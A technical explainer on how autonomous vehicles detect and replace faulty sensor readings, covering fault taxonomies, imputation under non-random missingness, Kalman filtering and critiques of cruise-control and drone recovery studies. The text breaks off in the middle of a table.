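# Recovering corrupted sensor readings in autonomous driving

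## What it means to replace a faulty sensor reading

A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes using sensors that measure, many times a second, its speed, rotation and position, and the distance and movement of whatever is around it. These readings can be wrong, for example when a connector works loose, ice forms over a laser scanner's window, or low sun shines into a camera. Once the vehicle's software has found a wrong reading, it can stop using that sensor, stop the car, or replace the reading with another value and drive on. Software that replaces the reading is called a recovery module, and the value it supplies is called a replacement value.

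Engineers want to replace faulty readings because the other two options have drawbacks. Cruise control cannot compute a braking force without a distance to the car ahead, and a car that stops in a motorway lane whenever a sensor briefly fails is a hazard. But a replacement value reaches the controller in the same form as a measurement, so the car brakes or steers on it even if it is wrong.

In strict engineering usage, a fault is an abnormal condition, an error is the wrong value that results, and a failure is the loss of the intended behaviour. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) takes these definitions from an industry safety standard but extends "fault" to cover outside conditions such as fog, which can ruin the output of a sensor that isn't broken. The wider definition is more useful for recovery because the controller gets a bad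 number either way.

### From sensor to brake command

On a motorway, a car under adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap to the car ahead. A radar behind its front bumper sends out a radio signal, and the radar's processor calculates from the echo that the car ahead is 40 metres away and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. The radar sends these numbers in a message over the car's internal network, and another computer unpacks it. For each new reading, the controller compares the measured gap with the set gap and calculates a deceleration, which the braking system turns into pressure at the wheels.

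Recovery sits between the unpacking and the controller, and it depends on two earlier steps. Fault detection means deciding that some reading is wrong. A common way to do it is to calculate the value that the reading ought to have and subtract:

residual = reading − expected value

If the residual is larger than a threshold, the software raises an alarm. In the example, a reading taken a twentieth of a second later should be about 39.75 metres. A reading of 60 metres leaves a residual of about 20 metres, and no car can open a gap that fast. But the car ahead may have changed lanes, so the radar is now measuring the distance to the next car. The reading is then correct, and replacing it would be a false activation. A lower threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false activations.

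The expected value can be calculated from equations or learned from recorded data. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024) compare the two approaches in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*. Model-based methods need little live data but require an explicit model of how the vehicle's inputs and outputs relate. Data-driven methods learn normal behaviour from many recordings, so their performance depends on the quality of those recordings. They also need a lot of computing.

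Fault isolation means deciding which sensor a wrong reading comes from. Suppose the wheel sensors give a speed of 20 metres per second and satellite positioning gives 25. At least one is wrong, but the two readings alone don't show which. That takes a third estimate, such as one calculated from accelerometer data, that agrees with one of them. Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one picture of the surroundings, does not remove the problem. Fusion systems can give a degraded input less weight, but as Possenti and colleagues note, this masks the degradation without identifying the faulty sensor.

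Zhao and colleagues stress that the same symptom in the data can have several causes: a broken sensor, a healthy sensor impaired by its surroundings, a cyberattack, or a healthy sensor that correctly registers a breakdown elsewhere in the vehicle. For example, a wheel-speed reading that drops to zero under braking may come from a dead sensor or a locked wheel. If the wheel has locked, replacing the reading with a smooth value keeps the system that should release the brake from detecting this. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, by the NASA engineers Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, counts a deviation as a sensor fault only when the system being measured is behaving normally.

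After detection and isolation, a gate decides when, and how strongly, the replacement value takes over. In its simplest form it is a weight g between 0 and 1:

value sent to the controller = (1 − g) × reading + g × replacement value

When g is 0, the reading passes through unchanged, and when g is 1, it has no influence. This kind of recovery module changes only the controller's input. Other fault-tolerant designs change the controller itself after diagnosing a fault.

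### What a car measures

Some of a car's sensors measure its own motion and position. Wheel sensors measure speed, and an inertial measurement unit measures accelerations and rates of rotation. Satellite positioning gives the car's location. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* attributes errors in that location to clock differences, atmospheric delays, uncertain satellite orbits and signals that arrive by more than one path. Each of these sensors outputs a few numbers at a time.

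Outward-facing sensors deliver far more. A camera image is rich in meaning but does not measure depth directly, and it is very sensitive to light and weather. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional point cloud. Fog, rain and snow thin the cloud and shorten the sensor's range. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, speed and angle. Darkness hardly affects it, and bad weather affects it less than it affects cameras or LiDAR, but reflections can produce "ghost" objects and other cars' radars can interfere with it. Ultrasonic sensors also measure distance.

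A missing number and a missing image need different repairs. A car's speed changes little from one moment to the next. Even in an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared, it falls by only 0.4 metres per second in a twentieth of a second, so a missing speed reading has a narrow range of possible values, and the repair has to supply only one number. A high-definition image has about two million pixels, and no equation of motion predicts what a child stepping out from behind a van will look like. A reconstructed image can also be right nearly everywhere and still omit the child. A repair may therefore recover something the driving software extracts from the image, such as the distance to an object, instead of the pixels themselves.

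### How readings go wrong

Most of the formulas below follow *From Faults to Features* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2025), which takes part of its list from Balaban and colleagues. x is the true signal and y is the faulty reading. The formulas leave out the small noise present in any working sensor.

| Fault | Formula | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset (bias) | y = x + b | A badly calibrated distance sensor makes every gap 2 metres too long. |
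| Drift | y = x + b(t) | A rotation sensor warms up and its error grows during the trip. |
| Stuck value | y = C | The speed reading stays at 22 metres per second while the car brakes. |
| Extra noise | y = x + e, where e averages zero but varies far more than normal | The measured gap jitters by metres and the brakes pulse. |
| Outliers | y = x + s(t)·e(t), where s is 1 at occasional random moments and 0 otherwise | For one reading, a reflection looks like an obstacle. |
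| Clipping | y = l if x < l; y = u if x > u; otherwise y = x | An accelerometer with a limit of 8 metres per second squared gives 8 in a harder stop. |
| Scaling | y = a·x | Worn tyres turn faster, so the calculated speed is a few per cent too high. |
| Missing data | no y arrives, or y = 0 | A plug shakes loose and the speed reading vanishes. |

The kind of repair that is possible depends on how much of the true signal survives. An offset, a drift or a scaling error leaves the shape of the signal intact, so a program that can estimate b or a can correct the readings. Estimating a true signal from a corrupted one is called reconstruction. A stuck or missing reading carries no information about the true signal once the fault begins, so the program has to estimate the values from other data, which is called imputation. Clipping falls between the two, because a clipped reading still shows that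 the true value is at or beyond the limit.

The same fault label can refer to different kinds of damage. In the formula above, noise is added to the true signal, so averaging several readings helps. Balaban and colleagues define a noise fault as an output made only of noise, so averaging cannot recover the signal. The same paper treats a lost signal as a reading stuck at zero, which is ambiguous in a car because zero is an ordinary speed. Any of these faults can be intermittent, and Balaban and colleagues rate intermittent faults the hardest to track. Small offsets and slow drifts are also hard to detect, because the reading stays close to its normal range and the residual stays small for a long time.

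### Where a replacement value can come from

The simplest replacement is the last good value, and ordinary car software already supports this. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes standards for the software in vehicle computers. Its *Specification of Communication* lets engineers set a deadline for a signal to arrive. If the signal is late, the software keeps the last received value, returns to the signal's initial value, or inserts a substitute fixed in advance. If the engineers specify no action, the software keeps the last received value. If they set no deadline, it does not check whether the signal is late. Engineers configure the timeout warning separately from the substitution, so a program could receive a substitute without the warning.

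A held value contains no information about anything that has happened since. Return to the 40-metre gap, closing at 5 metres per second, and suppose that the radar goes silent at the very moment the car ahead starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the following car keeps its speed, the true gap after t seconds is

gap = 40 − 5t − 3t²

which is 32 metres after one second and 18 after two. The held value is still 40.

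A motion model does better than holding the last value. Assuming a constant closing speed, it predicts 35 metres after one second and 30 after two. If the controller can tolerate an error of 3 metres, the held value is usable for a little under half a second and the model's prediction for a full second. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm, weighs such a prediction against each new reading. But a motion model doesn't account for the other driver's decision to brake. Its own errors also accumulate. Over ten seconds, an accelerometer offset of 0.1 metres per second squared makes the calculated speed wrong by 1 metre per second and the position wrong by 5 metres.

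Other sensors can supply the current measurements that the model lacks. For example, the distance might come from LiDAR, or the speed from satellite positioning. A virtual sensor uses a model or the readings of different sensors to calculate what a physical sensor would read. But fog degrades the camera and the LiDAR together, and a virtual sensor takes in the faults of its inputs. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* found that none of the mitigation strategies it reviewed, including fusion, solves the complete failure of a sensor, and it turned to redundancy for that case. Balaban and colleagues describe aerospace systems with up to four copies of a sensor, and name cost, weight, space and electrical power as reasons why designers resist adding more.

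The remaining source is patterns learned from past data. Engineers blank out stretches in recordings of normal driving and train a neural network to restore them. The network can learn relations between signals that nobody has written down as equations. Brandt and colleagues object to the usual form of this training because the blanked-out stretches don't look much like real failures, which tend to be persistent offsets, drifts and stuck values.

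Even a well-trained network returns what was typical in the recordings it was trained on. Suppose that, in situations like the example, the car ahead kept a steady speed nine times out of ten and braked hard once. The gap after two seconds is 30 metres if the car keeps its speed and 18 metres if it brakes. A network trained to minimize its average squared error will estimate 28.8 metres, which is wrong in both cases and almost 11 metres too long in the dangerous case, when the car brakes.

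### Why faults are rarely random

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, and *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (2025) gives the usual definitions. Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap doesn't depend on any values in the data, recorded or missing. A random network glitch in a car would be an example. Data are, confusingly, called *missing at random* when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values. This could describe camera frames that drop out more often in the cold, if the car also records the temperature. Data are *missing not at random* when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. An accelerometer that cuts out under violent braking fits this definition, and the paper gives the similar example of sensors that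 systematically fail under extreme conditions.

The third kind has many causes in vehicles. Glare, raindrops and fog degrade camera images when people also find the road hardest to see. Snow scatters laser light, and ice or mud blocks the LiDAR's window. Balaban and colleagues also list mechanical causes. Shock can crack the crystal in an accelerometer and change the scale of its output, or break the contact with a wire, so a sensor may fail during the impact it was most needed to measure. According to *Causal View of Time Series Imputation* (2025), time series data in real-world settings are rarely missing completely at random.

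This matters because an imputation program learns from moments when the reading was present and applies the lesson to moments when it was absent. That is sound only if

average of x, given the context, when missing = average of x, given the context, when observed

In an invented but plausible example, a car in some traffic situation decelerates at 8 metres per second squared in 10% of moments and at 1 in the other 90%. The sensor loses half of the hard-braking readings and 5% of the gentle ones. A simple program replaces each lost reading with the average of the surviving ones, about 1.4, but the true average of the lost readings is about 4.7. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because the sensor still loses hard-braking readings more often than gentle ones.

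*Closing the Loop* (2026) tested methods for irregular time series, holding the share of missing data constant and changing only the reason for the gaps. In one test with half of the data missing, the largest values were about a quarter as likely to survive as under random deletion. Every method did worse under every non-random pattern, which the paper attributes to the surviving data no longer determining the true values exactly, whatever the method. *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a value two standard deviations from the average gets nearly twice the deletion weight of an average one, and gives sensor saturation as a realistic cause of such gaps.

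*Enhancing Data Completeness in Time Series* (2025) describes standard imputation as generally inadequate when the chance that a reading is missing depends on its value. It points instead to statistical models that represent both the data and the reason for the gap. Such a model could treat missing accelerometer readings as evidence of hard braking. But it requires strong assumptions about how sensors fail, which can't be tested without the missing values.

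*The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) points out that the timing of gaps matters separately from their cause. Suppose a sensor takes 20 readings a second and loses 20 of them over ten seconds. If the lost readings are widely scattered, each has a good reading a twentieth of a second away on either side. If they are consecutive, they leave a full second with no data, as a disconnected sensor would. A program that repairs a stored recording can draw a line from the last reading before the gap to the first one after it, but a moving car has only the reading before the gap.

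### Acting on the value at once

The sensor signals in Brandt and colleagues' tests arrive every 50 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres between readings. Nobody can check a replacement value in that time, even if the car has a driver. Errors can also compound. If the replacement value overstates the gap, the controller brakes too little, the real gap shrinks, and the next value must be estimated in a more dangerous situation. Because these errors affect how the car moves, unlike a wrong entry in a stored table of measurements, recovering sensor readings is a safety function as well as a matter of data quality.

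A human driver is not a dependable check either. As of July 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA was still investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne matter that blocks the view. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect that its view had deteriorated or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine. The agency selected these crashes because visibility was poor, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

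Recovery can fail before it starts, because a module that waits for a fault alarm does nothing until the alarm comes. In a follow-up letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common and wrote that the drivers may have been unaware that the system was impaired. It asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and hand over control.

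## Cruise control that falls back on its own prediction

When an adaptive cruise control loses its gap reading, it can carry on with a forecast made from the last good ones. Suppose that two cars drive at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the following car's radar goes silent just as the leading car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The last measured closing speed was zero, so a forecast that assumes constant speeds gives a gap of 30 metres for as long as the radar is silent. If the following car does not brake, the true gap after t seconds is

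gap = 30 − 3t²

The gap is 27 metres after one second, 18 after two and 3 after three. The cars collide after about 3.2 seconds, when the following car is travelling 19 metres per second faster than the one in front.

The same forecast is nearly perfect over a single missed reading. At ten readings a second, braking this hard shortens the gap by only 3 centimetres before the next reading is due. Designers still use the constant-speed assumption for single steps. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), for example, uses it to predict the car's own speed. A longer outage needs a forecast that accounts for the other driver.

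Two research systems try to let cruise control fall back on its own predictions. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2020) predicts a car's motion from what the car in front is doing. *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains neural networks to return a car to normal driving after a cyberattack on its cruise control. Cyberattacks are relevant to sensor failures because the controller may not be able to tell an attacker's false data from a broken sensor's.

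### Predict, then correct

Wang and colleagues built their system on the Kalman filter, an algorithm that maintains an estimate and a calculated uncertainty for it. Let x be the list of quantities to estimate, such as the gap and the closing speed, and let P be the matrix of variances and covariances of the errors in x. Before each reading, the filter makes a prediction (marked with a minus sign):

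x⁻ = Ax

P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q

The matrix A contains the motion model. For constant speeds, it subtracts the closing speed times the time step from the gap and leaves the closing speed alone. Q adds uncertainty for everything that the model leaves out, such as braking. When a reading y arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

K = P⁻Cᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + γK(y − Cx⁻)

P = P⁻ − γKCP⁻

C selects the quantities that the sensor measures, R is the variance of the sensor's noise, and y − Cx⁻ is the residual. The switch γ is 1 if the reading arrives and 0 if it is lost. It comes from *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010).

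Suppose the filter estimates only the gap. It predicts 30 metres with a variance of 1, and the radar measures 32 metres with a variance of 3. K is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, so the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the less certain radar reading, to 30.5 metres, and its variance falls to 0.75.

If the reading is lost, γ is 0. The prediction stands as the estimate, P does not shrink, and the next prediction step adds more uncertainty. For the silent radar, assume that the last estimate had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in the gap and 0.3 metres per second in the closing speed. Assume also that Q represents random accelerations of about 1 metre per second squared, drawn afresh every tenth of a second. After t seconds, the variance of the predicted gap is then roughly

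0.04 + 0.09t² + 0.033t³

| Time without readings | Predicted gap | True gap | Error | Standard deviation calculated by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 27 m | 3 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 s | 30 m | 18 m | 12 m | 0.8 m |
| 3 s | 30 m | 3 m | 27 m | 1.3 m |

The calculated uncertainty grows far more slowly than the error. The filter treats unexplained accelerations as random pushes that mostly cancel out, but a braking car slows down the whole time. For the 12-metre error to be only two standard deviations, Q would have to represent random accelerations of almost 12 metres per second squared. With a Q that large, the filter would follow every noisy reading in ordinary driving.

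The low uncertainty estimate also causes trouble when the radar recovers. Suppose that after two seconds it correctly reports 18 metres. The residual is −12 metres, or about 14 standard deviations, so almost any fault test would reject the reading and the filter would keep its prediction of 30 metres. A rule that readmits a sensor after several rejections would fix this case, but it would also readmit a stuck sensor.

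Mo and Sinopoli studied how many readings a filter can lose before its expected uncertainty grows without limit. If errors multiply by a factor λ greater than 1 at every step, the share of readings that arrive must, for most systems, exceed

1 − 1/λ²

For λ = 1.1, that is about 17%. Their result assumes that each reading is lost at random, independently of the others and of the vehicle's motion. A car with a disconnected radar loses every reading during the outage, so a good average arrival rate over the whole trip doesn't protect it then.

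### A model of how cars follow each other

In place of constant speeds, Wang and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to simulate traffic jams on German freeways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s and the closing speed c:

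acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vc/(2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver wants on an empty road, a is the maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable deceleration. The desired gap s* consists of a standstill distance s₀, a distance that grows with speed at a rate set by the time gap T, and an extra margin when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The car brakes when the actual gap is much smaller than s*. The exponent δ sets how the acceleration decreases as the car nears v₀. Because the model has no reaction time, Wang and colleagues regard it as closer to adaptive cruise control than to a human driver.

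They used typical values for city traffic: a = 1, b = 1.5, δ = 4, v₀ = 33.75, s₀ = 2 and T = 1, in metres and seconds. With these values, the model gives the following accelerations one second after the leading car in the example starts to brake, while the follower is still travelling at 20 metres per second:

| Gap used | Closing speed used | Acceleration from the IDM |
|---|---|---|
| 27 m (correct) | 6 m/s (correct) | −6.0 m/s² |
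| 30 m (old) | 6 m/s (correct) | −4.7 m/s² |
| 30 m (old) | 0 m/s (old) | +0.3 m/s² |

If a car loses its reading of the gap to the car ahead but still knows that car's speed, it brakes almost as hard as it should. If it loses both readings, it speeds up slightly. A recovery module can also calculate the missing gap by adding up the speed differences over time, as long as it still receives the speed of the car ahead.

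The filter in Wang and colleagues' system estimates the following car's position and speed. It receives the leader's position and speed from the following car's sensors or from safety messages, which connected vehicles broadcast by radio over about 400 metres. When the leader brakes, the model predicts that the follower will brake too, so a sharp drop in the follower's measured speed leaves only a small residual. A constant-speed model would leave a large residual for the same correct reading. Wang and colleagues specifically warn that a vehicle that mistakes another car's unexpected braking for a fault may discard the information and react too late.

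The IDM has its own weakness in emergencies, because its formula has no upper limit on braking. Treiber and colleagues designed it to brake harder than necessary when a crash threatens, so that simulated cars don't collide. If the follower in the example has still not braked after two seconds, the model gives a deceleration of about 44 metres per second squared, more than four times what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road. A filter that used this value unchanged would predict that the car slows down faster than it can.

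### Dropping a flagged reading

Under Wang and colleagues' recovery rule, the filter predicts the car's position and speed at each step and compares them with the readings. If the fault detector raises no alarm, the filter corrects its prediction as usual. If it does, the filter discards the reading, keeps the prediction as its estimate and starts the next step from there. Discarding the reading sets γ to 0 in the equations above, even though the reading arrived.

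The usual fault detector for a Kalman filter is the chi-squared test. For a single reading it calculates

χ² = residual² / S, where S = CP⁻Cᵀ + R

S is the variance the filter predicts for the residual, and a χ² above a chosen threshold raises the alarm. The test is reliable only if a healthy sensor's residuals average zero, follow a bell curve and have variance S.

Delay breaks the first of these conditions. Computing and radio transmission take time, so the follower responds to what the leader did τ seconds ago. The filter needs an equation that uses only the present state, so Wang and colleagues replaced the car's current speed with its speed at time t − τ. This omits the speed change during the delay. If the car brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared and the delay is half a second, the old speed is 1 metre per second too high. The predicted position then moves 10 centimetres too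 far in every tenth of a second, which biases the residuals in one direction.

A shift like this increases both false alarms and missed faults. If the alarm triggers when the residual is more than two standard deviations from zero, and delay raises the average residual by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises from about 5% to 16%. The chance of detecting a fault that lowers the reading by three standard deviations falls from 84% to 50%.

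To deal with the shift, Wang and colleagues replaced the chi-squared test with a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns from fault-free driving alone and draws a boundary around the residuals it has seen. The boundary need not be centred on zero or have the shape that a bell curve implies. They trained four versions, each leaving a different share of the normal residuals outside the boundary. When recent residuals have been small on average, the system uses a tight boundary to catch subtle faults. When they have been large, it uses a loose one to avoid discarding good readings. But a lasting fault would also raise the average, making the detector more tolerant of that fault.

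The same three researchers tried another remedy in *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation* (2020). They added the speed change lost to delay to the quantities the filter estimates, and went back to the chi-squared test. With no faults present, a 1.5-second delay had moved the average position residual from −0.003 to −0.436. Estimating the extra quantity brought it back to −0.097.

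### High detection scores and no recovery score

For their test, Wang and colleagues used the recorded speed of one vehicle from a connected-vehicle trial in Michigan as the leader's speed. It was sampled ten times a second, with 400 seconds used for training and 200 for testing. They simulated the follower with the IDM plus a small random term, then added four kinds of fault to its position and speed readings: single spikes, bursts of noise, constant offsets and drifts. No fault lasted more than 20 readings, or two seconds. In the subtlest setting, a typical offset was about 0.2 metres in position or 0.2 metres per second in speed. They did not test missing readings separately, arguing that a missing value can be treated as a spike or an offset.

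They scored detection by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random faulty reading as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the subtlest faults the results were:

| Delay | Chi-squared test without the IDM | Chi-squared test with the IDM | One-class classifier with the IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
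| 0.5 s | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 s | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the leader's data and the IDM. The classifier added between 0.006 and 0.014 in this setting. Its advantage was smallest at the longest delay, although delay was the reason for introducing it.

These scores also depend on the kind of delay. In the augmented-state paper, the delay varied randomly around its average. At an average delay of 1.5 seconds, the chi-squared test with the IDM scored only 0.58 for faults with a variance of 0.1, compared with 0.92 in the earlier paper, where the delay was fixed at 1.5 seconds. The varying delay may not explain the whole drop, because the later test also used a simpler filter that did not adapt its noise settings. Adding the extra estimated quantity raised the score from 0.58 to 0.73.

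The first paper has "recovery" in its title, but its results tables cover only detection, not how far the replacement values were from the true position and speed during a fault. The second paper reports a mean squared error, but for residuals in fault-free driving. It is therefore unknown how long the predictions stay usable, or whether they would last through even a two-second outage.

Wang and colleagues did not report a recovery error, and their simulation would probably have made it look too small. The simulated follower moved according to nearly the same equations that the filter used to predict it, so the motion model was almost exactly right by design. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real vehicle may depart from the model. They also assumed that the leader's data were sound, and they fixed the follower's path before adding the faults, so a poor replacement value could not make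 the car brake late.

### TRACER's trigger

TRACER also relies on the IDM, but uses it first to decide when to step in. Instead of comparing a reading with a prediction, TRACER asks how strongly a car in the measured situation should react to small changes. It calculates three sensitivities:

β₁ = change in acceleration per extra metre of gap

β₂ = change in acceleration per extra metre per second of the leader's speed

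β₃ = change in acceleration per extra metre per second of the car's own speed

These follow from differentiating the IDM formula. For example, β₁ = 2a(s*)²/s³. In sensible driving, the first two are positive and the third is negative, because a driver accelerates more when the gap widens or the leader pulls away, and less when already going faster. *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles* (2024) takes these conditions, known as rational driving constraints, from Wilson and Ward (2011).

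TRACER adds tighter limits. Yang and colleagues fitted the IDM to recordings of production cars with adaptive cruise control and used it to simulate traffic without attacks. They discarded the first 200 seconds, while traffic was still settling, and used the lowest and highest values of each sensitivity in the rest as fixed bounds. Recovery starts if any of the three sensitivities falls outside its bounds.

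The traffic simulation had six vehicles on a 300-metre ring road, one or two of them with adaptive cruise control. In the recovery tests, each attack lasted 30 seconds. Two of the six attacks closely resemble faults from the previous section. The fixed-speed attack gives the controller a stuck value, and data poisoning adds noise. The table shows the average errors in the recovered values.

| Attack | What happens to the cruise control | Time until recovery starts | Gap error | Speed error |
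|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed | Its speed input stays at the value it had when the attack began | 8.7 s | 0.32 m | 0.12 m/s |
| Phantom | It receives another vehicle's data about the car ahead | under 0.1 s | 0.28 m | 0.07 m/s |
| Mixed | As in the phantom attack, with a delay as well | under 0.1 s | 0.25 m | 0.08 m/s |
| Blinding | It follows a more distant vehicle and misses those in between | under 0.1 s | 0.21 m | 0.09 m/s |
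| Malicious acceleration | The attacker adds random disturbances to its acceleration command | under 0.1 s | 0.29 m | 0.10 m/s |
| Data poisoning | The attacker adds noise to the gap and relative speed | under 0.1 s | 0.41 m | 0.10 m/s |

The trigger fired in all ten trials of every attack. The fixed-speed attack took longest to set it off because, in steady traffic, a stuck speed reading is almost correct at first. Yang and colleagues explain that the error has to build up in the gap before a sensitivity leaves its bounds. At the speeds in the simulation, the car covers more than 200 metres in that time.

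All of these trials contained an attack, so they don't measure how often recovery activates when there is none. The calibration data can't measure this either, because the bounds were set at the extremes of that attack-free data and nothing in it could trigger recovery.

### Recovery by imitation

Once triggered, TRACER uses two neural networks. The first takes the last eight observations, covering 0.8 seconds, and estimates what the gap, speed and relative speed would be without the attack. Yang and colleagues trained it to remove random noise that they had added to simulated normal driving data. The second network, the recovery policy, turns the estimate into the speed the car should have a tenth of a second later.

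The policy learned by adversarial imitation. One network chooses speeds, and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish those speeds from the choices of an expert, in this case the fitted IDM. The two networks are trained against each other. Yang and colleagues trained one policy on clean data and a second on noisy data, then refined the second using the discriminator from the first. In the phantom attack, the complete method had an average gap error of 0.28 metres, compared with 1.10 metres for the clean-data policy alone.

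The method had a lower average gap error in every attack than the six neural networks it was compared with, but its lead was sometimes tiny. Under data poisoning, its error was 0.408 metres and the runner-up's was 0.410, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs, which was more than 0.25 metres. Its lead was clearest in the blinding attack, where the next best method had an error of 0.77 metres.

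Ranking models by speed error alone can be misleading. In the blinding attack, a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had a speed error of 0.41 metres per second, which accumulated into an average gap error of more than 7 metres. In the fixed-speed attack, the Transformer had half TRACER's speed error but a gap error of 10 metres, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign that accurate speeds are not enough. But its speed error of 0.06 metres per second can add up to a gap error of at most 1.8 metres over 30 seconds. The other 8 metres must have another cause, so this result is weak evidence against the Transformer.

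TRACER's gap errors look small, but the test was easy. The percentage errors in the paper imply that the true gap averaged about 33.7 metres, and its minimum during the attack was 33.4 metres. A program that always returned 33.7 metres would never have overstated the gap by more than about 0.3 metres. None of the six comparison methods was that simple, and none was a Kalman filter, so the results do not show how much the trained networks add.

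The recovered gap also uses information that a real car might lack. TRACER calculates this gap by adding up the differences between the leader's speed and the recovered speed, and the equations treat the leader's true speed as known. In a phantom attack, however, the attacker has replaced the data about the leader.

### When hard braking is real

A recovery module that steers towards normal driving is dangerous if the unusual reading is correct. Putting the cruise-control parameters from Yang and colleagues into their formulas shows what the trigger would calculate in the lost-gap example if the radar kept working and the leader braked:

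| Situation | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady ring-road traffic: 24.7 m/s, gap 33.7 m | 0.070 | 0.27 | −0.067 |
| Steady driving in the example: 20 m/s, gap 30 m | 0.075 | 0.24 | −0.074 |
| Leader has braked for one second: gap 27 m, closing at 6 m/s | 0.27 | 0.48 | −0.29 |

After one second of real braking, the first and third sensitivities are about four times as large as in steady driving, and the second has doubled. The ring-road traffic varied so little that bounds based on it would almost certainly exclude these values, and TRACER would then treat the emergency as an attack. Steady traffic at 20 metres per second might also fall outside the bounds, because that is well below the usual speed in the simulation.

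The values still have the right signs, so the braking situation is rational by Wilson and Ward's conditions. It counts as abnormal only under the limits taken from steady traffic.

Yang and colleagues report no test with real hard braking, so we don't know how the networks would then respond. Their training is a concern because the first network learned to treat departures from simulated normal driving as noise to be removed, and a fast-shrinking gap is such a departure. If the network replaces the true gap and relative speed with typical values, the policy's input will show no need to brake. The expert it learned from, the fitted IDM, also brakes weakly. One second into the emergency, with every reading correct, the fitted IDM brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, compared with 6.0 for the version that Wang and colleagues used.

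Wang and colleagues' filter is similarly biased towards the behaviour of the IDM. Suppose the leader brakes on an icy road and the follower slides. The model predicts a rapid loss of speed, but the follower's speed sensor correctly shows that the car is hardly slowing. If the residual is large enough to trigger the alarm, the filter replaces the correct reading with the lower speed the car would have had on a dry road. The controller could then brake too little, because it underestimates how fast the car is approaching the leader.

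Calibrating TRACER's bounds on recordings that include emergency stops would let it accept more readings of real braking. The wider bounds would also miss more attacks or detect them later, and the fixed-speed attack already goes unnoticed for almost nine seconds. A second, independent measurement of the leader's speed would distinguish real braking from an attack more directly, because real braking changes both measurements while a fault in one sensor changes only one. The radio messages in Wang and colleagues' design could provide this second measurement if the follower also measured the leader's speed with its own radar.

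## Virtual sensors that take over from physical ones on small robotic vehicles

A drone that loses a motion sensor has to predict only its own movement, which depends mostly on commands from its own software. This is easier than predicting what another driver will do, as a cruise control must when it loses its radar, but the drone has less time to react. Suppose a hovering drone's gyroscopes, which measure how fast it rotates, wrongly report a roll of 46 degrees per second. The controller rolls the drone the other way to compensate, and the drone turns over and crashes.

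Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, built a recovery module that temporarily prevents crashes caused by corrupted sensor readings. It runs a virtual sensor alongside each physical one on a drone or small ground rover, and switches to the virtual sensor when their readings differ too much. They designed it to counter deliberate attacks, but a broken sensor would also trigger it.

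### From logged flights to predicted readings

The virtual sensors rely on a model of how the vehicle moves:

next x = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

For a quadcopter, the state x has 12 numbers for its position, velocity, angles and rotation rates. The input u is the state the vehicle is meant to reach, such as a target roll angle, and y is the predicted output. Because u is a target and not a motor command, the model covers the controller, the motors and the vehicle's body together.

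Choi and colleagues find the matrices A, B, C and D by system identification, which means fitting an equation of a chosen form to recorded inputs and outputs. They log random missions with many different manoeuvres. Because the sensors record at different rates, the researchers draw smooth curves through the data and sample the curves at one common rate. An algorithm then searches for the coefficients that give the smallest prediction errors.

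A one-number version shows the principle. Assume that

next roll rate = a × current rate + b × target rate

and that the target is 20 degrees per second. If the log shows rates of 10, 11 and 11.9 in a row, then 10a + 20b = 11 and 11a + 20b = 11.9, so a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. A real log has thousands of noisy rows that no coefficients fit exactly, so the algorithm looks for the best compromise.

The module then converts the predicted state into what each sensor should read:

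| Physical sensor | How the module calculates the expected reading |
|---|---|
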